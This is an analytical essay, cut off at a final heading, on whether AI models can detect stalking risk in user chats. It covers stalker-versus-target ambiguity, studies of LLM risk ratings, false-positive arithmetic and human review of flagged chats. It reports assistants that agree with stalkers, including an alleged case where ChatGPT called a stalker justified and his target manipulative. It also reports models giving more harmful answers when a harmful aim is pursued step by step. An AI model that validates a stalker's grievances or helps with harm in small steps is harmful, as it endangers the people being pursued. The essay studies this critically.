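If even part of the Dadig account is accurate, an assistant may raise or lower risk as well as observe it. An assistant that agrees with a stalker could be worse for him than the isolation that SRP assessors look for, since he would have company that seemed to approve. The plaintiff in *Doe v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in April 2026, similarly alleges that ChatGPT described her as manipulative and her stalker as rational and justified, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*.

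An assistant's agreement also makes the conversation harder to interpret. Suppose a user complains that his former girlfriend is ignoring him, and the assistant answers that she sounds cruel and asks what else she has done. He then lists ten more grievances. A reader who saw only his messages would see his anger grow over an evening and might rate him as fixated, without knowing that the assistant had drawn out some of that anger by asking. Similarly, the logs that the Florida deputies received contained Zhou's messages without ChatGPT's replies, so the deputy who saw rehearsal in them could not judge whether the replies had calmed Zhou, provoked him or made no difference.

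A cold or disapproving assistant would distort the record in the other direction. A user who gets a lecture may stop mentioning the woman, and his messages would then look as if he had lost interest, when he may have moved to another chatbot.

A listener can keep somebody talking without taking his side. Clinicians who treat stalkers do this routinely, because they need the patient's account. So keeping dangerous people talking is not a good reason to make an assistant agreeable, even if OpenAI could report Zhou only because he wrote so freely.

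None of this proves that agreement makes stalking more likely. Dadig was severely ill, and he might have done the same things without a chatbot. An assessor therefore needs to read both the user's messages and the assistant's, and to establish first who introduced an idea and whether the user returned to it later without prompting. If a man calls his former girlfriend a liar in his first message, that shows more about him than if he agrees when the assistant suggests it.

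### Four messages that fit a stalker or a target

An assistant may also misjudge whether its user is the stalker or the victim. Suppose someone sends four messages over two weeks. The first is "We broke up in April, and I still can't get through a day without dealing with him." The second asks which evenings he is likely to be at the gym they both use. The third asks whether a no-contact order covers a school concert they both have to attend. The fourth is "I've saved every message since the spring. People need to see what he's really like."

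The user may be a target planning for her safety. She is tired of his calls, wants to train when he isn't there, hopes the order will keep him away from her at the concert, and has saved the messages as evidence. She may equally be a stalker who can't stop thinking about him, wants to run into him at the gym, is looking for an exception to an order against her, and plans to humiliate him. Because her messages fit both readings, a program that matched them against the table would find a past relationship, possible fixation, possible pathway behaviour and a court order in either case.

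An assistant can't tell from the number of stalkers and targets in the population whether a user is more likely to be one or the other. Stalking is common, and every target has at least one stalker, although some stalkers have several targets, so neither group is rare enough to rule out. Nobody knows which group is more likely to ask a chatbot for help.

These further facts would help to separate the two readings:

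| Further fact | Suggests a target | Suggests a stalker | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for contact to stop | The user did, and he continued | He did, and the user continued | The user may leave out his request |
| Whom the order restrains | Him | The user | A stalker may have obtained an order with a false complaint |
| Why the user wants the gym times | To go on other evenings | To be there when he is | The user can claim either purpose |
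| What the user has changed since April | Changed number, moved, altered routines | Opened new accounts after he blocked the old ones | A stalker may also move, perhaps to be nearer to him |
| Who will see the messages | Police, a lawyer or a victims' charity | His employer, his family or the public | A target whom police ignored may also go public |

The court order is the most useful of these facts because a judge has already considered who needed protection. But a user might describe the order wrongly, and an assistant normally can't check. The judge may also have heard only one side, or a false complaint like those some people in *Study of Stalkers* had made.

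Some stalkers deliberately pose as the victim. A federal judge in Seattle sentenced Sumit Garg to nine years in prison for cyberstalking. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he threatened his victims, police and prosecutors in thousands of emails and texts, and tried to make his victims look like the stalkers. Resentful stalkers may not need to lie, because they could answer every question in the table with what they believe is true and still sound like targets.

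A user's actions are better evidence than their feelings of whether they are the target or the stalker, because a target and a resentful stalker may both be frightened, angry and certain that the other person is to blame. A target planning for her safety is usually trying to keep away from the stalker, while he is usually trying to get closer to her. There are exceptions, such as a mother who has to meet her stalker to hand over their children.

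The user's reaction to a suggestion can also help. If the assistant suggests asking the gym's staff or a victims' charity to help keep the two apart, a target may well find that useful, while someone hoping to meet him will probably keep asking which evenings he goes. But a woman who has already changed her number and her route to work may reasonably refuse to give up her gym too.

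## Can a language model rate these factors reliably?

Language models can find many of the risk factors in written text, and in a few small tests their ratings have come close to those of trained people. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model's ratings of a user's conversations predict stalking or violence.

Finding risk factors, agreeing with trained raters and predicting harm are separate abilities. A model finds a factor if it identifies a user's message, such as "I drove past her flat again last night to see if the light was on", as a sign of unwanted surveillance. It agrees with trained raters if it rates the whole case as clinicians would after reading the same material. It predicts well if the users it rates as high risk go on to stalk or hurt people more often than those it rates as low risk. Even a model that agreed perfectly with clinicians would share their errors, including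 the many false alarms at the Melbourne clinic.

### Finding factors in text

Recent models are good at judging short, explicit texts. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compares nine of them with people who had rated the same online comments. The models' average agreement with the typical human rating was 0.87 for violence and 0.76 for humiliation, where 1 is perfect. But hostility in online comments is usually explicit, whereas the message about the light in the flat contains no threat or insult.

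In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) studied the help that stalking victims find online, using a decade of posts from the Reddit forum r/Stalking. They had to remove posts by people who seemed to want help abusing someone. Two researchers sorted 132 posts and agreed closely on which to remove (0.90). A classifier built on Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, then scored 0.96 out of 1 on 100 hand-sorted posts. This score, the F1, combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

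The task in this test was easier than the one an assistant faces in telling stalkers from targets. A forum post often sets out the whole story, and a label counted as "correct" if it matched the judgment of human readers. A resentful stalker who sincerely described himself as the victim could mislead both the model and the readers. Abusive posters were also rare. Of 3,039 questions about abuse involving technology, 242 (8%) came from posts with abusive intent. If the 100 test posts had a similar mix, and the score measured success at finding victims, a program that labelled every poster a victim would also have scored 0.96.

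British police are developing tools for stalking too, but these start from the victim's side. Cheshire PCC's *Cheshire leads the way with technology to help identify stalking behaviours sooner* describes a program that will read the reports call handlers write while talking to a victim and send possible stalking cases to a specialist unit, even if nobody has used the word "stalking". University of Warwick's *STARIST* describes a related project that will extract evidence from text and audio for investigators. Even if both work well, they will not show how a model performs when the stalker is the only person talking.

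### Automatic labels on real chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses material much closer to what an assistant sees. It covers 391,562 messages from the chatbot logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking.

The researchers read samples of the logs, drew up 53 labels and refined them to 28. Some labels describe the user's messages, such as endorsing a delusion, declaring romantic interest or expressing thoughts of violence against others. Others describe the chatbot's messages, such as flattering the user, claiming to be sentient or encouraging violence. Each label has a definition with examples of what does and doesn't count. The definition of encouraging violence, for instance, excludes fiction, video games and metaphor.

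A version of Google's Gemini 3 then read each message, along with the three before it, and scored from 0 to 10 how well each label fitted. The label for violent thoughts counted only if it scored 9 or 10. To check the labels, the researchers judged 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each one. The model's agreement with the majority was 0.57, compared with 0.61 for the researchers' agreement with each other.

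Most of the model's mistakes were labels it shouldn't have given, although its overall result sounds almost as good as a person's. It missed only 8 of the 191 messages that deserved a label but wrongly labelled 116 of the other 369. Half of the 560 messages were in the check because the model had already labelled them, so the researchers also looked separately at the half they had drawn at random. In that half, the model wrongly labelled 12% of the messages that didn't deserve a label. So few messages did deserve one that these mistakes made up 30 of the model's 49 labels.

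Two researchers also read all 133 messages that the model had labelled as violent thoughts, and confirmed 82 of them (62%). In the smaller check, 8 out of 10 had been right, but ten messages are too few for a reliable estimate. Nobody read all the unlabelled messages, so the number of violent thoughts that the model missed is unknown.

The model was worse at rating the chatbot's messages. When it labelled one as encouraging or enabling violence, people agreed in only 3 cases out of 10. This matters because an assessor needs to know whether the chatbot provoked the anger in a user's messages.

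Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read. A flag could similarly select conversations for review, as long as someone reads them. However, the tool labels single messages, and even a correct label for a violent thought doesn't mean the user is likely to act on it.

### Rating a whole case

An assessor using a risk instrument makes a judgement about a person, based on everything the assessor knows. In *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025) gave this task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. They used the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol-18 (TRAP-18), which combines the eight warning behaviours with ten longer-term characteristics, such as a personal grievance, a mental disorder and a history of criminal violence.

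The researchers prepared a disguised, 2,850-word account of one real man. He had a severe paranoid psychosis and was acting on personal grievances, so he may have had more in common with a resentful stalker than with a terrorist. GPT-4o at first described the instrument inaccurately, and the researchers gave it a teaching guide of about 2,400 words. It then rated the case in less than two minutes. Two trained coders rated it independently, one in two and a half hours and the other in three.

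On the eight warning behaviours, GPT-4o and both coders gave identical ratings. The researchers then repeated GPT-4o's part of the exercise five times:

| Warning behaviour | Both human coders | GPT-4o, first comparison | GPT-4o, five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation | Present | Present | Present in 4 |
| Leakage | Present | Present | Present in 5 |
| Direct threat | Present | Present | Present in 5 |
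| Identification | Absent | Absent | Present in 1 |
| Last resort | Absent | Absent | Present in 1 |
| Pathway | Absent | Absent | Present in 0 |
| Novel aggression | Absent | Absent | Present in 0 |
| Energy burst | Absent | Absent | Present in 0 |

Each of the three errors was in a different repeat, so only two of the five repeats matched the human coders on all eight behaviours. Agreement among the repeats was 0.69. If an operator used GPT-4o this way, a user's rating could change from one day to the next even if the user had written nothing new.

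Ratings of the ten longer-term characteristics matched less well. The two coders disagreed about two of them, giving an agreement of 0.58. GPT-4o's ratings differed from one coder's on two characteristics (an agreement of 0.62) and from the other's on four (0.23). Rewording a confusing item corrected GPT-4o's rating of it, but in the same run the model rated the man as having a history of criminal violence, which neither coder had found.

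Repeating the exercise would not expose every error, because a model can make the same mistake each time. In all five repeats, GPT-4o reported that the man's thinking and emotions had changed in the way the instrument describes, but both coders had marked this change as absent.

One case is very little evidence, and the study was not fully independent. The coder whose ratings served as the standard had conceived the project, and Reid Meloy, one of the four researchers, owns the TRAP-18 and earns income from it. Acklin and colleagues say the study needs to be replicated and want human assessors to remain in charge.

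Their method also has a problem when applied to conversations, because they told GPT-4o to rate a factor as absent when the evidence was unclear. That may be reasonable with a full case file, but with a chat history the right answer would often be "unknown".

GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, so newer models may not make the same mistakes. Later tests have used other instruments or simpler questions. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (Farber, 2025) used the HCR-20 to compare language models with experts on invented cases. The models agreed with one another more than the experts did, but they gave higher risk scores. They also gave more weight to history and fixed factors, and less to recent improvement, than the experts did.

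The models' emphasis may be a mistake for stalking, because the HCR-20's history items predicted it poorly in the Toronto study. The models' agreement with one another doesn't show that the emphasis is right, since they may all overrate the same facts.

*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* tested two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, on the less demanding task of assessing risk from people's short accounts of their own experiences, 50 of which were about domestic violence. The models usually identified the type of risk, and their severity ratings agreed substantially with the ratings those people gave. But no published study appears to have compared a language model with trained assessors on the SAM or the SRP.

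### Noticing a pattern over time

The warning signs in a stalking case may appear weeks apart, in separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system in which a model trained for safety reasoning records earlier signs of serious risk in short, factual notes called "safety summaries". OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations only if they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

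For example, a user might write on Monday that he wants to make his former girlfriend afraid to leave the house. On Thursday, in a new conversation, he asks when a particular gym opens. Without the note, ChatGPT would probably tell him. With it, ChatGPT could ask why he wants to know, refuse to help him find her and try to calm him down.

OpenAI tested how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in conversations written to resemble high-risk situations. In long single conversations, this rate improved by 16% for harm to others and by 50% for suicide and self-harm. Across separate conversations, it improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in May 2026.

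These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If they are relative gains, a 52% improvement could mean going from 50 safe responses in 100 to 76, or from 10 to about 15.

The tests also measured ChatGPT's replies, not whether a user was dangerous. A cautious reply can be right even if the user is harmless, so a model can do well on these tests without being able to tell who will hurt someone. OpenAI gives no false positive rate. It found that in ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. But most ordinary chats are unlike the difficult cases, such as when a heartbroken man mentions his former girlfriend's gym and means her no harm.

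OpenAI also rated the summaries themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, but an average can hide a few serious mistakes. For example, if a summary said that a user was under a court order when she had actually obtained one against her stalker, ChatGPT might treat her as the stalker.

Other work suggests that models handle danger less well when it emerges gradually or is less openly disclosed. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), simulated users pursued a harmful aim either in one message or in small steps. All three models tested gave much more harmful answers when the users went step by step. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a model scored chatbots' replies. It agreed with clinicians more closely when the simulated user was in imminent danger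 and spoke openly about it than when the risk was lower or less openly disclosed.

The user's relationship to the target may also affect a model's judgement. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) argues that models are slower to refuse when a request concerns an intimate partner than when it concerns a stranger. If this also applies to former partners, models are most lenient about the kind of stalking that is most likely to involve violence.

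*TRACE* (2026) offers a scale for judging intent from a whole conversation. One level covers sensitive but innocent conversations, and another covers conversations that are clearly heading somewhere harmful, although the latest message could still be answered safely. The second of these levels would suit many stalking cases, but *TRACE* is mainly about whether an answer would contain harmful material, and a stalker may ask for information that is harmless in itself, such as a gym's opening hours.

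### Predicting what happens next

In *ConVAWG*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing prediction, but with fictional people. They created 200 cases of abuse and stalking, drawing on British crime statistics, legal definitions and official reviews of domestic killings. GPT-5.2 wrote more than 6,000 message exchanges for these cases. Each exchange had an escalation level from 0 (normal interaction) to 4 (severe threats or violence). Models then read a case's earlier exchanges and forecast the level of the next one between the perpetrator and the victim.

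| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Assume that the level will stay the same | 70% |
| Longformer, a small model trained on the dialogues | 67% |
| Qwen3.5, which wrote a possible next exchange first | 47% |
| Qwen3.5, asked directly | 35% |
| GPT-5.2, asked directly | 18% |

GPT-5.2 did so badly because it predicted the highest level about 80% of the time. An assistant that made the same error would treat most troubled relationships as emergencies. Newer models may do better, and the two results for Qwen3.5 show that performance depends heavily on how the model is asked.

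Assuming no change gave the most correct forecasts, but it could never predict that things would get worse. Longformer flagged a third of the first severe incidents in advance, with no false alerts.

Those warnings may depend on how the stories were made. Lyu and colleagues programmed events to come closer together as the abuse became more severe, so a model could learn that pattern without learning anything about real abusers. When they tested the trained models on real online discussions that might end in personal attacks, the best AUC was 0.64 on Wikipedia and 0.56 on Reddit. Both are better than chance, but a quarrel between Wikipedia editors is very different from stalking.

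### The test that is missing

A proper test would use real conversations with known outcomes. Researchers could ask people entering a stalking clinic or starting probation to share their chat histories, then follow them for several years, as the Melbourne researchers did. They would also need volunteers from the general public, because most of an assistant's users are not known stalkers. Police records would miss many incidents, so the researchers should also interview participants and, where safe, the people they had pursued.

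The comparison group would be just as important. It should include people who were angry, jealous or grieving after a breakup but harmed no one, as well as stalking targets planning for their safety and novelists writing about stalkers. An easy comparison group would make any method look good. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a study of attempts to get round models' safeguards, used 183 invented harmless chats about subjects such as cooking and travel, which made a detector seem to work better than it did. The researchers therefore relied instead on 2,000 real conversations of similar length to the harmful ones.

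Only some of the harmless users should explain themselves. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) uses simulated users to compare a suspicious-looking question on its own with the same question after the user has clarified an innocent purpose. For stalking, the test would also need users who give a false explanation, since a model that accepted every excuse would be easy to deceive.

Trained assessors and the model should then rate the same conversations without knowing what happened afterwards. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial template from suicide prevention, in which four experts and a language model rated 100 real transcripts from a crisis text line for young people. A stalking version would ask them to rate each factor as well as the overall risk, and would let them answer "unknown". Researchers should run the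 model several times on each case. They should also leave out well-known cases such as Darren Zhou's, because the model may have learned about the arrest from news reports in its training data.

Rating each history at several points would show how early a warning was possible. Researchers should also compare the model with a simple filter for explicit threats. A stalking instrument is worth adding only if it detects danger earlier, identifies people the filter misses or raises fewer false alarms.

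The sample would have to be large. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model that flagged all of 30 users who later became violent could still miss almost 10% of such users in the long run. If it also flagged none of 3,000 harmless users, its false positive rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Even the Melbourne clinic had only about nine violent cases, so finding 30 in a wider group would take a very large study.

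Interventions would complicate the results, as they do in studies of the instruments. Researchers could not ethically ignore an immediate threat, so they would have to record every intervention and analyse those cases separately.

A smaller study could start much sooner. Clinicians trained in the SAM or the SRP could rate a few hundred shared chat histories, and so could several current models. This would at least show whether their ratings agreed and which factors were hard to rate. Testing whether the ratings predict harm would probably require help from the companies that hold the conversations. Moore and colleagues have asked these companies to share anonymised records with independent researchers, including worrying cases in which no one reported harm. Those cases could supply much of the comparison group.

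## How many users would be wrongly flagged, and who would they be?

An assistant's screen would wrongly flag almost half of its users if it made mistakes as often as the stalking instruments do in clinics. A real screen should do far better, because most people never write anything that resembles stalking. But nobody has measured how much better, and small differences in specificity determine whether most flags are right or nearly all are wrong. Many of those wrongly flagged would probably be people who write about pursuit, fear or violence for other reasons, including the targets of stalking.

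### One million users

A hypothetical service has one million users, 1,000 of whom are stalking someone. If its screen has 70% sensitivity and 55% specificity, like the assessor in the earlier example of 1,000 known stalkers, it will flag 700 of the stalkers. It will also wrongly flag 45% of the other 999,000 users, or about 450,000 people, so only about one in 640 flagged users will be a stalker.

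In the earlier example, 35% of the flags were correct. This example has the same sensitivity and specificity, but the base rate is 0.1% instead of 26%.

If specificity rises to 99.9%, the screen wrongly flags about 1,000 people and still finds the 700 stalkers, so 41% of the flags are correct. That might be accurate enough for deciding which conversations a person should read.

Violence is much harder to predict because it is rarer. Suppose 50 of the million users will seriously hurt somebody they are stalking. That is 5% of the 1,000 stalkers, close to the share of people at the Melbourne clinic whom police later charged with stalking violence. Even if the screen catches all 50, at 99.9% specificity it also flags about 1,000 other people, so only about 5% of the flags are right. For half the flags to be right, the screen could wrongly flag no more than 50 people in the million, which requires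 99.995% specificity.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the same difficulty in detecting mental health emergencies and compares it to testing for a rare disease. The company accepts some false positives in order to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

These calculations count each user once, but a screen that reads every message has many chances to flag the same user wrongly. Suppose each harmless user sends 1,000 messages a year and the screen wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. If the mistakes were random, it would flag about 1% of harmless users each year, or 10,000 in a million. In practice the mistakes would probably cluster, so fewer people would be flagged, but some of them repeatedly. An operator that advertises 99.999% specificity therefore needs to say whether the figure is per message or per person.

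### Ordinary users are easier to clear

In the clinics, even the people who did not stalk again were known stalkers. One of them might have phoned his former partner 200 times, ignored a court order and remained furious with her. An assessor had to distinguish him from a very similar man who would stalk again, so a high false positive rate is not surprising.

Most people ask an assistant about recipes, spreadsheets or homework, and a screen is very unlikely to flag them wrongly. Its overall specificity could therefore be very high even if it judged difficult cases no better than a clinician.

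For example, suppose that 50,000 of the harmless users write about a painful breakup, a feud, a frightening former partner or a violent story, and the other 949,000 do not. If the screen wrongly flags 2% of the first group and one in 100,000 of the second, it wrongly flags about 1,010 people, nearly all of them in the first group. Its specificity is 99.9% overall but only 98% among people who write about these subjects.

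If it did no better with those 50,000 people than the assessor did with known stalkers, it would wrongly flag about 22,500 of them. Overall specificity would still be 97.7%, but only 3% of the flags would be correct.

| Assumptions for one million users | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 stalking; sensitivity 70%, specificity 55% | 700 | about 450,000 | 0.16% |
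| 1,000 stalking; sensitivity 70%, specificity 97.7% | 700 | about 22,500 | 3% |
| 1,000 stalking; sensitivity 70%, specificity 99.9% | 700 | about 1,000 | 41% |
| 39,000 stalking; sensitivity 70%, specificity 99.9% | 27,300 | about 960 | 97% |
| 50 violent; sensitivity 100%, specificity 99.9% | 50 | about 1,000 | 5% |

### How many users are stalking someone?

The table's figure of 39,000 comes from the ONS estimate that 3.9% of people aged 16 and over in England and Wales experienced stalking in a year. Because the survey counts targets, we have to assume that each target has one stalker, that each stalker has one target, and that stalkers use AI assistants as much as everybody else. None of these assumptions is exactly true, and Brett Dadig, for example, pursued at least eleven women.

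With 39,000 stalkers, 97% of the flags would be right, but the screen could still miss most of the stalkers because it can only find people who write about what they are doing. If only 1,000 of the 39,000 wrote enough for anyone to recognise the stalking, and the screen found 700 of those, it would have found fewer than 2% of all the stalkers. Many of the correct flags would also concern brief episodes that were already ending. A flag on a man who sent three unwanted texts and then stopped might count as correct without preventing anything.

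The same survey suggests that about 39,000 of the million users have recently been targets. At 99.9% specificity, the screen would wrongly flag no more than about 960 people in total. Wrongly flagging 2.5% of the targets would reach that limit, even if the screen wrongly flagged no one else. Specificity of 99.9% is therefore a demanding assumption if many targets ask the assistant for help.

### What human reviewers can correct

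An operator can have people read flagged conversations before it acts on them. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review a flagged exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, act against the account or refer the case for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria.

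Suppose that reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags. The result then depends on how many of the wrong ones they dismiss:

| | Before review | If reviewers dismiss 90% of wrong flags | If reviewers dismiss 50% of wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalking | 700 right, 999 wrong (41% right) | 630 right, 100 wrong (86% right) | 630 right, 500 wrong (56% right) |
| Violence | 50 right, 1,000 wrong (5% right) | 45 right, 100 wrong (31% right) | 45 right, 500 wrong (8% right) |

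The 90% figures are optimistic because reviewers read the same words that misled the software. Even the Melbourne clinicians, who also had interviews and offence records, raised many false alarms about violence. Review also creates new misses. In the violence example, reviewers dismiss five of the 50 dangerous users whom the software had found.

At 99.9% specificity, a service with 100 million users would produce about 170,000 stalking flags each time it screened everyone. Spending ten minutes reviewing each flag would take about 28,000 hours, or a year's work for 18 people. If the service screened everyone weekly and flagged as many people each time, it would need more than 900 reviewers. Ten minutes is very little time for a case spread over two months of messages. The trained coders in the study by Acklin and colleagues each needed at least two and a half hours for one short case account.

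Reporting on OpenAI suggests that reviewers have already struggled with much less ambitious work. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that had to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing ones. A backlog is especially harmful with threats, because a reviewer may recognise the danger only after the attack.

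OpenAI can hire more readers. It has reportedly taken on hundreds of contractors to read transcripts and improve ChatGPT's answers (Ferreira, 2026, *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*). But judging whether an answer is helpful takes a different skill from judging whether a user is dangerous. What investigators look for also matters. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at one time looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

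OpenAI's description of its review process does not give the share of flags that reviewers dismiss or how many dismissals prove mistaken. The company's European moderation statistics would be hard to convert into either figure. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, and that the company counts warnings under suspensions.

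Users who appeal can expose some mistakes. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* covers Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears complaints about social media platforms' decisions. In its first 1,500 rulings, it overturned more than three-quarters of the platforms' decisions. That isn't an error rate for moderation in general, because people mostly dispute decisions they think are wrong, and the platforms lost some cases because they never supplied the content. AI users can appeal only after learning that the company has acted, and they may not be able to see a flag that leads to no further action.

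### People who could look like stalkers

Stalking victims planning for their safety ask many of the same questions as stalkers. On the Reddit forum that Tabassum and colleagues studied, 92% of the questions about abuse involving technology came from posts without abusive intent. A screen that treated such questions as suspicious would have been wrong most of the time. The share would be different on a general assistant, because the forum attracts victims.

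Police sometimes arrest the person who called them. WFTV, an Orlando television station, reports the account of a Florida woman who had just ended a relationship, came home to find her house damaged and called 911. Her former boyfriend told deputies that she had punched, scratched and kicked him, and they arrested her for domestic battery. She spent 24 hours in jail. Investigators later concluded that some of the evidence against her might have been fabricated with AI. No chatbot had flagged her, and the deputies had heard from both people, which an assistant cannot do.

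People venting after a breakup may write that they want to kill someone. Some of the non-violent people surveyed by Almond and colleagues had said similar things to others. Breakups are so common that there would be many flags even if few people did this. If 20,000 of the million users went through a breakup in a year and 2% of them wrote a message like this, that would be 400 people.

Saying something that sounds like a threat to a company can have serious consequences, even for someone with no weapon or plan. Salon's *Delay, deny, depose* (2024) describes a Florida woman who, on a call about a health insurance claim, repeated a phrase associated with the recent killing of an insurance executive. The FBI passed the call to local police, who treated it as a threat. She told them that she owned no weapons and was not a danger to anyone, but a judge set her bond at $100,000. She was angry at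 an insurer rather than a former partner, but here too strangers had to judge whether the speaker meant it.

Any method that looks for patterns over time risks wrongly flagging novelists. A user who asks one question about following a woman home may be curious, but a user who returns to the subject every night for six months looks fixated, even if they are writing a book. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to tell fictional talk of violence from real danger. A reviewer can check whether the names, streets and dates in the story also appear when the user talks about their own life. This will not settle every case, because novelists borrow from life and a stalker can present a real plan as fiction.

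Intrusive thoughts are unwanted images or impulses that horrify the person who has them. Someone might write, "I keep picturing myself pushing my sister down the stairs, and I'm scared to be near her." A filter for violent thoughts could flag this message, although the writer is asking for help getting rid of the thought and is avoiding her sister. A user who is planning harm usually writes about wanting or arranging it, but a short message may not show the difference.

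People with psychosis may also send alarming messages about enemies and persecution. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 700 people in a million. If the screen flagged all 700 and none was stalking anyone, they would make up about 70% of the roughly 1,000 false flags allowed at 99.9% specificity. Some people with psychosis do stalk, so a screen can't exclude them. But Churcher and Nesca found that psychosis was associated with slightly less violence, so strange beliefs alone are poor evidence of danger.

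Dialect can change the meaning of a message. In Irish English, "I'm after seeing her outside the gym" means that the writer has just seen her there, but a reader who doesn't know the construction might think he is pursuing her. Software that learns from labelled examples is likely to make more mistakes with dialects that were missing from the examples or that the labellers misunderstood. The Victorian Law Reform Commission has warned that risk tools may overestimate danger among Aboriginal people because of a similar gap in the groups studied. An operator could check for this by comparing false positive rates between dialects, since a low overall rate can hide a high one in a small group.

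### The woman who called Claude a diary

In late September 2026, deputies in Lee County, Florida, arrested a 30-year-old woman after Anthropic reported her conversation with Claude. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) gives the wording and times from the arrest report. At 5:10 a.m. on September 26, she allegedly wrote that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office right away. At 1:07 the next morning, she allegedly wrote "This is 100% last chance I'm done" and added that she had got a new gun that day.

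*'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's software flagged the messages and human reviewers judged them serious enough to report. Deputies detained the woman at home without incident. Prosecutors charged her on September 30 under a state law on written threats, and the court set her arraignment for November 2. International Business Times UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026) reports that she faced up to 15 years in prison and that booking records listed a bond of $10,000. The sheriff said she told investigators that she uses AI like a "diary".

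A reviewer had good reasons to take the messages seriously. The sender named a place, wrote in the first message about acting immediately, and in the second mentioned a weapon and expressed what sounds like last-resort thinking. To dismiss the messages, a reviewer would have had to be confident that a person announcing an attack and a new gun was only venting.

There are also reasons for doubt. About 20 hours after promising to attack at once, she was still writing to Claude, which suggests the first message was an exaggeration, though it doesn't make the second one harmless. The news accounts don't report whether she owned a gun or had ever gone near the building. They quote only two messages from a longer conversation, so it isn't even clear whether "last chance" was addressed to the sheriff's office or to the chatbot. Anthropic's reviewers may have been able to read more of it.

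Her remark about a diary might explain why she wrote so freely, but it doesn't show whether she meant what she wrote. It matters more for whether she was threatening anyone, since a person who believes nobody will read her words can't be trying to frighten a reader. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) points out that the Florida law covers written threats made in a way that another person may view. A court may therefore have to decide whether a chat with Claude qualifies.

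The charge adds little evidence of danger. In WINK News' *Felony or free speech* (2022), three legal experts said the same law was poorly written and lacked safeguards for constitutional rights. The Lee County Sheriff's Office had arrested more than 50 children under the law since 2016. In this case, the office was also the alleged target of the threat.

Whether Anthropic was right to report her does not depend on whether she would have attacked. Suppose one in ten people who write such messages would go on to shoot someone. Nine in ten reports would then be about people who would not have shot anyone, but a company that ignored all such messages would be reckless. Asking the police to check on her would be reasonable. A long prison sentence would require much stronger evidence, and Anthropic does not decide sentences.

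A simple filter could have found these messages, as it could have found Darren Zhou's threats. The case shows how hard it is to judge a flag even when the words are plain, and most stalking flags would be based on vaguer words.

### What a wrong flag and a missed case cost

The harm of a wrong flag depends on what follows it. At the least, a stranger reads something private. If the assistant treats the user as a possible threat, a stalking victim may not get help avoiding her stalker, and someone with intrusive thoughts may decide it was a mistake to mention them. If the company closes the account, the user may lose years of saved work. A police visit can be frightening or dangerous, and someone with delusions of persecution may see it as confirmation. Someone who is arrested can lose their job even if prosecutors drop the case.

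A missed case can end in a death, though more often the stalking continues. The target may not know that the conversation exists, in which case she cannot ask anyone to review it.

In the best-known missed case, which did not involve stalking, OpenAI's systems did flag the user, who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days in June 2025. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but managers decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. In February 2026, the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province has since sued OpenAI, claiming that the company could have prevented the shooting. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, suggests that Anthropic is now trying to avoid a similar failure. If companies respond to such cases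 by reporting more people, they will catch some dangerous users but also report more who are not dangerous.

As a rough comparison, suppose that a serious attack is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary police visit. If a visit always prevented the attack, visits would do more good than harm whenever more than about 1% of the flags were right, so the 5% in the violence example would be enough. But if a visit prevented only one attack in ten, about 9% of the flags would have to be right, and 5% would be too low. Whether visits do more good than harm therefore depends on how well the police response works, as well as on how accurate the software is.

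This comparison leaves out that a wrong flag can harm more than just the user. If the user is really the one being stalked, an officer who contacts the man she wrote about may tell him that she has been saving his messages and planning how to avoid him.

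## What should an assistant or its operator do at each level of concern?

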